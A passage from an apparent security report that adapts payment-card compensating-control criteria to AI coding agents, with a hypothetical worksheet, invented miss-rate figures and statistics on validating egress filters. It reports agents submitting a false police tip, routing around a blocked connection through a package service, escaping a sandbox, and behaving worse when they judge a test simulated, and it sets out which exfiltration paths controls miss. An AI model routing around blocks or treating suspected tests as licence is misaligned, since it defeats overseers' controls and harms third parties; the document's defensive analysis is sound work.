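A narrower response would have been to allow only approved sites. That would have suited Haiku's task badly, since the point was to visit random pages. A more basic problem is that reading the police page was harmless but writing to it was not, and approving the site would have allowed both.

A filter that sees little more than the site's name cannot allow page fetches while blocking form submissions. One that decrypts the traffic could allow the method browsers normally use to fetch a page and block the one they use to submit a form, much like Codex's optional limit on request methods. This would probably have blocked the false tip. However, websites do not use these methods consistently. Some use the submission method for harmless searches, which the filter would block. Others let a fetch request change something, such as confirming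 a subscription through a link, which the filter would allow.

The method also cannot show whether a submission is acceptable. Haiku's job included performing tasks on web pages, and many useful tasks end with submitting a form. A filter may be unable to distinguish a genuine enquiry to a shop from a false tip to the police. Even a filter that checked the full text of the tip could not have detected that the model had not witnessed anything.

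A company can avoid part of this problem by controlling the system that receives the agent's output. If Anthropic had given Haiku a copy of the police page with a disconnected form, the model could have submitted the same false tip without it reaching the police, and the researchers would still have learned that the model was willing to submit it.

### What a total cut-off costs

Copied pages are a limited substitute for the live web, because live sites change, require logins and respond to what a visitor does, and nobody can copy more than a small part of the web. An agent that performs well on copies may fail on the originals, and the developer may not find out until after release. AISI had opened its connection for a similar reason. An attacker who can download any tool is more dangerous than one who cannot, so an offline test may underestimate what a model could help that attacker do.

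The more awkward problem is that a model may notice the test is simulated. In Anthropic's replications, models did severe harm only when they thought something about their surroundings was fake. A model that behaves badly in an offline test may be reckless, or it may have correctly worked out that nobody could get hurt. Good behaviour is reassuring only to the extent that the simulation was convincing. Anthropic also suspects that training in simulated environments biases models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure, which is dangerous if the model later works on the real internet.

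Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. That seems right, because the models often had poor grounds for concluding that they were in a simulation. Following this recommendation also makes offline results more useful, though it may count some harmless behaviour against a model.

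For evaluations of unreleased models, the cut-off is probably justified despite its drawbacks. People outside the test never agreed to take part, and most of the victims Anthropic reached did not know anything had happened until the company told them. A total cut-off is also much easier to verify than AISI's finer controls, because any outside connection other than the one to the model is a fault.

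## The payment-card test applied to an AI agent, with a completed worksheet

A developer can cut an agent off from the internet during a test, but a coding agent at work needs access to software packages, a place to store code and the service that runs its model. A company therefore usually has to leave some connections open and decide whether the controls around them are good enough. The six criteria in Appendix B of PCI DSS can guide that decision, but they refer to payment-card requirements, so they need some rewording for agents.

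### The criteria restated for agents

PCI SSC has not published a version of its criteria for AI agents. The wording below adapts those criteria for this report and has no official standing. "The required control" means a rule the company would enforce on the agent itself if it could.

1. Intent and rigor: the substitute has to prevent the same harm as the required control, whether the agent fell for a trick, made a mistake or ignored an instruction. It has to apply to every action, not only to the ones that somebody happens to review.
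2. Similar level of defence: on every path by which the agent could cause the harm, the substitute has to stop about as many attempts as the required control would have stopped. Those paths include the programs that the agent starts and the services that act on its requests.
3. Above and beyond: the substitute has to add something to the controls that the company already owes for this agent.
4. What counts as an addition: a control that the company already has to apply to this agent does not count. A control that it has to apply only elsewhere may count if the company extends it to the agent, and an existing control may count in combination with new ones.
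5. Additional risk: the company also has to deal with whatever gets worse because it cannot control the agent's own choices, such as damage inside the area where the agent has permission to work.
6. Now and in the future: the substitute has to work for the model, tools and settings in use today, and the company has to test it again when any of them changes. It cannot excuse an earlier period in which the agent ran without any such control.

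A similar level of defence is the hardest of these criteria to judge, because agent-level enforcement has no fixed level. Encryption protects a password from interception at every login, but Anthropic's auto mode classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. If that classifier were the required control, a substitute with a similar miss rate on similar attempts would arguably pass, even though it would let some records through. A company whose agent has no published figures cannot make this comparison. It can only judge how well the substitute meets the objective, so it should probably be stricter about that.

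### A filter that the company already owes

An ordinary outbound filter does not count as a substitute inside a card-data environment, because PCI DSS already requires that filter there. Similarly, if a company's own security policy requires an outbound allowlist on every machine that handles customer records, the company cannot also offer that allowlist as the substitute. Whoever wrote the policy expected both a filter on the machine and a trustworthy user at the keyboard, so counting the filter twice would leave only one of the two protections.

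More companies are likely to be in this position, because official advice increasingly treats such filters as ordinary practice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, lists limiting an agent's network access, with a strict allowlist where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

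A company does not have to implement a control just because an agency recommends it, but it must once it writes the recommendation into its own policy or promises the control to a customer.

This treats companies unevenly. A careless company with no filtering policy could count an ordinary allowlist as extra, while a stricter competitor with the same allowlist could not. "Above and beyond" tests whether a company has made up for the missing control, but it is a poor measure of how safe the result is. An assessor has to judge the level of defence separately, and the careless company may well fail that part.

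### The completed worksheet

A hypothetical company uses a closed coding agent to fix bugs in its customer database software. Some bugs appear only with real data, so the agent reads real records through a tool server connected to the database. A second tool server connects the agent to the company's bug tracker. Both tool servers originally ran outside the agent's sandbox. The agent runs in a container on a company-managed machine, where company policy already requires an outbound allowlist. The approved hosts are the service that runs the model, a code-hosting site and a package registry.

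The company adds two controls. It lets a request to an approved host through only if the request carries credentials issued to the agent's current session, as Anthropic did for traffic from Cowork to Anthropic's own service. It also routes the tool servers' traffic through the proxy.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The agent must block any action of its own that would send customer records outside the company. |
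| 1. Constraints | The vendor controls the agent's training and safety checks, and offers no way to inspect a tool call before it runs. The company asked for one and the vendor declined. Two other agents allow it, but neither can work with the database software. Invented records do not reproduce the faults. |
| 2. Definition of compensating controls | The proxy decrypts requests to approved hosts and passes only those that carry the current session's credentials. Both tool servers run inside the filtered network, and the one for the database can connect only to the database. These controls work in combination with the existing allowlist, which does not count by itself. |
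| 3. Objective | Original: no outsider obtains customer records through the agent. Substitute: no outsider obtains them through network traffic from the agent, the programs it starts or its tool servers. |
| 4. Identified risk | The agent could put records in its replies or in code that the company later publishes. It could also save them in a company account where outsiders can read them, or damage the database. The proxy holds decrypted traffic, which makes it a target. To reduce these risks, the agent has a read-only database account with a limit on records per session, only staff can talk to it, and a developer checks its code before publication. Few people can administer the proxy, which does not store the content of requests. |
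| 5. Validation | An engineer who did not build the controls has the agent's own commands and tool servers try to send invented customer records to test accounts outside the company. The engineer makes 300 varied attempts on each path, then stops the proxy and confirms that all traffic stops. The report gives the date, the model version, the settings and every failure. |
| 6. Maintenance | An automatic test tries each path daily and raises an alarm if an attempt succeeds or does not appear in the log. The security manager repeats the full validation before any change of model, tool or approved host. Approval ends after six months, or sooner if the vendor offers a way to inspect tool calls. |

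The constraint needs this much detail because it is weaker than in PCI SSC's typical case, an old system that nobody can update and that the company may have inherited. A company usually chose its coding agent recently and could choose another, so it has to explain why a more controllable one would not meet its needs. The worksheet does not count written instructions to the agent as enforcement, because the model may not follow them.

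The sentence about invented records matters most. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), six agencies from five countries advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assessor who took that literally would reject the whole arrangement, however good the proxy was. A less literal assessor would still ask whether the agent needs the records. Taking the records away from the agent would protect them better than any filter, and a company that can do this has no constraint to document on the worksheet.

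The two objectives also differ. The substitute's covers only network traffic, so an employee could copy a record from the agent's reply and email it to someone. The company has listed this gap as an identified risk.

If the proxy cannot decrypt requests to an approved service or recognise the service's credentials, the company should remove the service from the allowlist or supply what the agent needs another way, such as through an internal copy of the software packages.

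The case for moving the tool servers is simpler. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* adopts a principle from Ethane, an earlier design for company networks, that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point of enforcement. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends the same egress controls for browsing, email, messaging, shell commands and add-on skills, but reports that only some agents have even basic network filtering. Rerouting works for tool servers the company runs. If a tool server runs on someone else's machine, the proxy can check the request but not what the server does next, so the company should treat the server as an approved host with unusually wide powers, or do without it.

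Even if every path has a filter, access controls usually take no account of what the agent did earlier. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that they can prohibit kinds of action but usually not sequences of actions. Reading a customer record is harmless, and so is posting a comment on the code-hosting site, but posting a comment after reading a record may be a leak. The company could have the proxy block all posts to outside services once a session has read a record. Taint tracing is a more precise method, in which software labels data with its origin and keeps the label attached as the data moves. Keeping the label attached is difficult when the agent can rewrite a record in its own words, so blocking the posts is probably more reliable.

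This worksheet covers one agent on one machine. PCI SSC's 2026 guidance calls for companies that also use the customized approach to document each instance of a compensating control separately, which is a good habit for agents generally. The same coding agent on a developer's laptop would have different tool servers and might bypass the company's proxy.

### Comparing three designs with invented figures

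A rough calculation shows what each addition contributes. All its shares and miss rates are invented.

Suppose the company could group all attempts to send out customer records by the path they take, and that 70% go to hosts that are not on the allowlist, 25% to approved hosts, and 5% through tool servers outside the sandbox. Each path has a miss rate, the proportion of attempts on that path that the controls fail to stop. The residual risk per attempt is each path's share multiplied by its miss rate, added up across the three paths.

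| Path (invented figures) | Share of attempts | Miss rate, allowlist alone | Miss rate, with session binding added | Miss rate, with tool servers also routed through the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted hosts | 70% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Approved hosts | 25% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Tool servers | 5% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| **Residual risk (weighted average)** | | **30.7%** | **6.95%** | **2%** |
| **Worst path** | | **100%** | **100%** | **5%** |

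The three averages come from these sums:

- Allowlist alone: (0.70 × 0.01) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.307
- With session binding: (0.70 × 0.01) + (0.25 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.0695
- With tool servers routed through the proxy as well: (0.70 × 0.01) + (0.25 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.02

The 1% miss rate for unlisted hosts allows for an occasional fault in the filter. An allowlist does not block uploads to approved hosts, so its miss rate there is 100%. Session binding does not reduce that rate to zero, because the agent could still use the company's own account to put a record where outsiders can read it.

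These are rates per attempt, so the yearly risk also depends on how often the agent tries.

Judged by the average, session binding looks far more valuable than rerouting the tool servers, because it removes 23.75 percentage points of risk and rerouting removes another 4.95. On that basis, a company with time for only one would choose session binding.

### When an attacker chooses the path

That choice would be a mistake if the company faces an attacker who knows how the agent connects to other systems. The attacker would avoid the unlisted hosts and send everything through the tool servers, where every attempt succeeds until the company reroutes that traffic. Rerouting alone would not help, because the attacker could switch to the approved hosts. The worst miss rate drops from 100% to 5% only when the company makes both additions.

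The average is misleading because it gives the most weight to the path with the most attempts, while an attacker looks for the path with the weakest control. In this example, 70% of the weight falls on unlisted hosts, where the allowlist does well, so the company gets credit for stopping attempts that an informed attacker would never make.

An agent can also change paths when no attacker is involved. In July, after OpenAI's ordinary outbound controls blocked one agent's direct connection, the agent went through the package service instead. If an agent keeps looking for another path each time it is blocked, the shares the company measured before installing a filter will not hold afterwards.

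Most companies probably face a mixture of accidents and deliberate attacks. If one attempt in ten comes from someone who picks the weakest path and the other nine follow the shares in the table, the overall miss rate becomes 37.6% for the allowlist alone, 16.3% with session binding and 2.3% with both additions. The rate with session binding more than doubles, from 6.95%, because that design leaves one path unprotected and relies on few attempts taking it. An assessor should look at the worst path as well as the average, and give the worst path more weight wherever prompt injection is a realistic threat.

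Even the best design is vulnerable to repeated attempts. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Blocking is much more effective if the first few refusals also end the session and alert someone.

Few good published figures are available to replace the invented ones. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only one paper under network egress control. That paper tested two filters, one for messages between agents and one for outgoing information, against hundreds of simulated attacks. This setup is quite different from a coding agent behind a proxy, so for now a company has to measure its own miss rates.

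### What a clean test can establish

Suppose the engineer makes 300 attempts on one path and the controls block them all. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time. For small *p*, this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

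So after 300 clean attempts, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean attempts. Anthropic tested Opus 5's browser use with auto mode in 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. If the scenarios were independent, the same rule would put the upper limit at about 2.3%.

The worksheet specifies 300 attempts on each path because a total of 300 would leave too few on the rarer ones. If 300 attempts were split according to the shares in the table, only 15 would go through the tool servers. Even with no misses in those 15, the miss rate on that path could still be as high as 18%, and an attacker needs only one weak path.

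It is also hard to make the trials independent. A filter that blocks a request under a fixed rule will block the same request every time, so 300 copies amount to a single trial. The engineer has to vary the destinations, programs, credentials and types of record. Even then, the limit applies only to attempts like those the engineer thought of, and a good attacker will look for others. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems before deployment, which should widen the range of attempts, but they would use AI systems only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. They also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes.

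The result holds only for the model and configuration the engineer tested. A new model may try paths the old one didn't, and a new approved host adds a path nobody has tested. OpenAI had validated its sandbox before agents got out of it in July. Adding agents also changes the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing groups of agents with one member deliberately compromised, because probing a single agent cannot reliably show how a compromise would spread. If the imaginary company lets its coding agent hand work to a second agent, it needs to repeat the validation with both.

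### Two layers that may fail together

A company that is unhappy with one control's miss rate may add another. The benefit depends on how independent the two controls' failures are, as with OpenAI's two layers of network isolation. If each control misses 10% of attempts and their failures are independent, the pair misses 1%.

Two layers that each miss 10% of attempts will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, 5% if the second misses half of what gets past the first, and 10% if the same attempts defeat both, in which case the second layer adds nothing. Even a fairly weak correlation of 0.3 between the failures would raise the joint rate from 1% to 3.7%. The company cannot tell which case it is in by testing each layer separately, even if it measures both miss rates honestly.

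The allowlist and the session check in the worksheet run on the same proxy. A faulty update or a stolen administrator password could disable both, so it would be wrong to multiply their miss rates as if they were independent. A network firewall with different administrators would be a better second layer. To measure how much the firewall's misses overlap with the proxy's, the engineer can collect the attempts that got past the proxy and try them against the firewall. If only a few got past, the engineer can turn off the proxy's checks in a closed test environment and see what the firewall stops.

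### Substitute controls in other standards

NIST does not yet have an official set of agent controls against which a company could measure a substitute. It is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among its proposed use cases. (An executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) But the discussion draft that NIST (2026) issued in January covers predictive AI. The agent overlays should eventually help a company determine what it is already required to do, because a control in an overlay would be an existing requirement for anyone who has to follow it.

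The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover agents, but unlike the card standard, they are voluntary. A company that can't follow one can do something else without getting permission or proving that the alternative is equivalent. The agencies organise their advice around "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. They count an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, so they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The worksheet starts from the harm, so it covers a leak of customer records whether or not prompt injection caused it.

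The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the card test. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to companies that provide the most advanced models. Measure 6.2 lets them depart from the listed security measures if their alternatives achieve the same objectives. For example, the Code lists sandboxes as a way to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company. A developer that could not use a sandbox would need another measure that reduces that risk.

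The Code prints each objective beside the measure that serves it, so a company has less room to choose an easier objective than on the PCI worksheet. The company must also justify its alternative in writing to the EU's AI Office. The Code is looser in other respects. A company does not have to show that it could not use the listed measure, since the Code gives "organisational context and digital infrastructure" as an example of a reason to depart from it. Measure 6.2 also has no "above and beyond" rule, so a company could presumably rely on one control for two objectives if it achieved both.

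These security measures protect the model's parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and unauthorised release, but they do not protect a customer's records. The Code's chairs expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and the imaginary company would not be one of them. The Code is also voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

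### Where the card test fits agents badly

PCI DSS protects payment-card account data, which has a clear boundary. The card number is the "defining factor" for cardholder data, and software can search for it because its format is known. An agent could leak information that has no known format, for example by summarising a customer's medical complaint without repeating any database field. NIST, NSA and CISA also mention harms other than leaks, such as unauthorised financial transactions, contact with outsiders and the manipulation of physical equipment.

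A serious limitation of the test is that it can only judge a substitute against a written objective. A company could complete excellent worksheets for twenty rules and still have no protection against a harm that none of them names. For example, Anthropic seems to have had no rule against false tips to the police until Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip. General restrictions on what an agent can reach protect better against unforeseen harms because they do not depend on predicting what the agent will do. The worksheet is useful for checking one important rule, but those restrictions should be in place first.

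The annual timetable also fits poorly, because a company may change its agent's model several times between assessments. PCI DSS calls for upkeep in the meantime but does not name events that should trigger a new review. The EU Code names such events for its model reports, which companies must update when something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. Its examples include further training, access to new tools, and serious incidents or near misses involving a similar model. It also generally requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models.

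The worksheet's maintenance field uses both ideas. They work less well for a closed agent, because the vendor may change the model without telling anyone. The company can ask for a fixed version or for notice of changes, and if the vendor refuses, the daily tests become more important. Those tests may catch a control that has stopped working, but they are unlikely to show that a new model is better at getting around one that still works.

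Organizations may also come to treat completing the form as if it secured the agent. Kashyap's (2026) opinion article, *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?*, calls for better governance of AI in place of "compliance-driven security theatre". The phrase is polemical, but the history of card security partly supports it. CardSystems passed its audit while keeping data it should not have kept, and many companies in Verizon's figures fell out of compliance within a year of passing.

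A worksheet filled in honestly can still expose a bad substitute, and would probably have exposed Rackspace's. That benefit is lost if the company writes the entries to get approval and the assessor checks only that no field is empty. An assessor can make it harder for such entries to pass by choosing one claim from the validation field and repeating the test on the spot, for example by having the agent try to send an invented customer record through a tool server.
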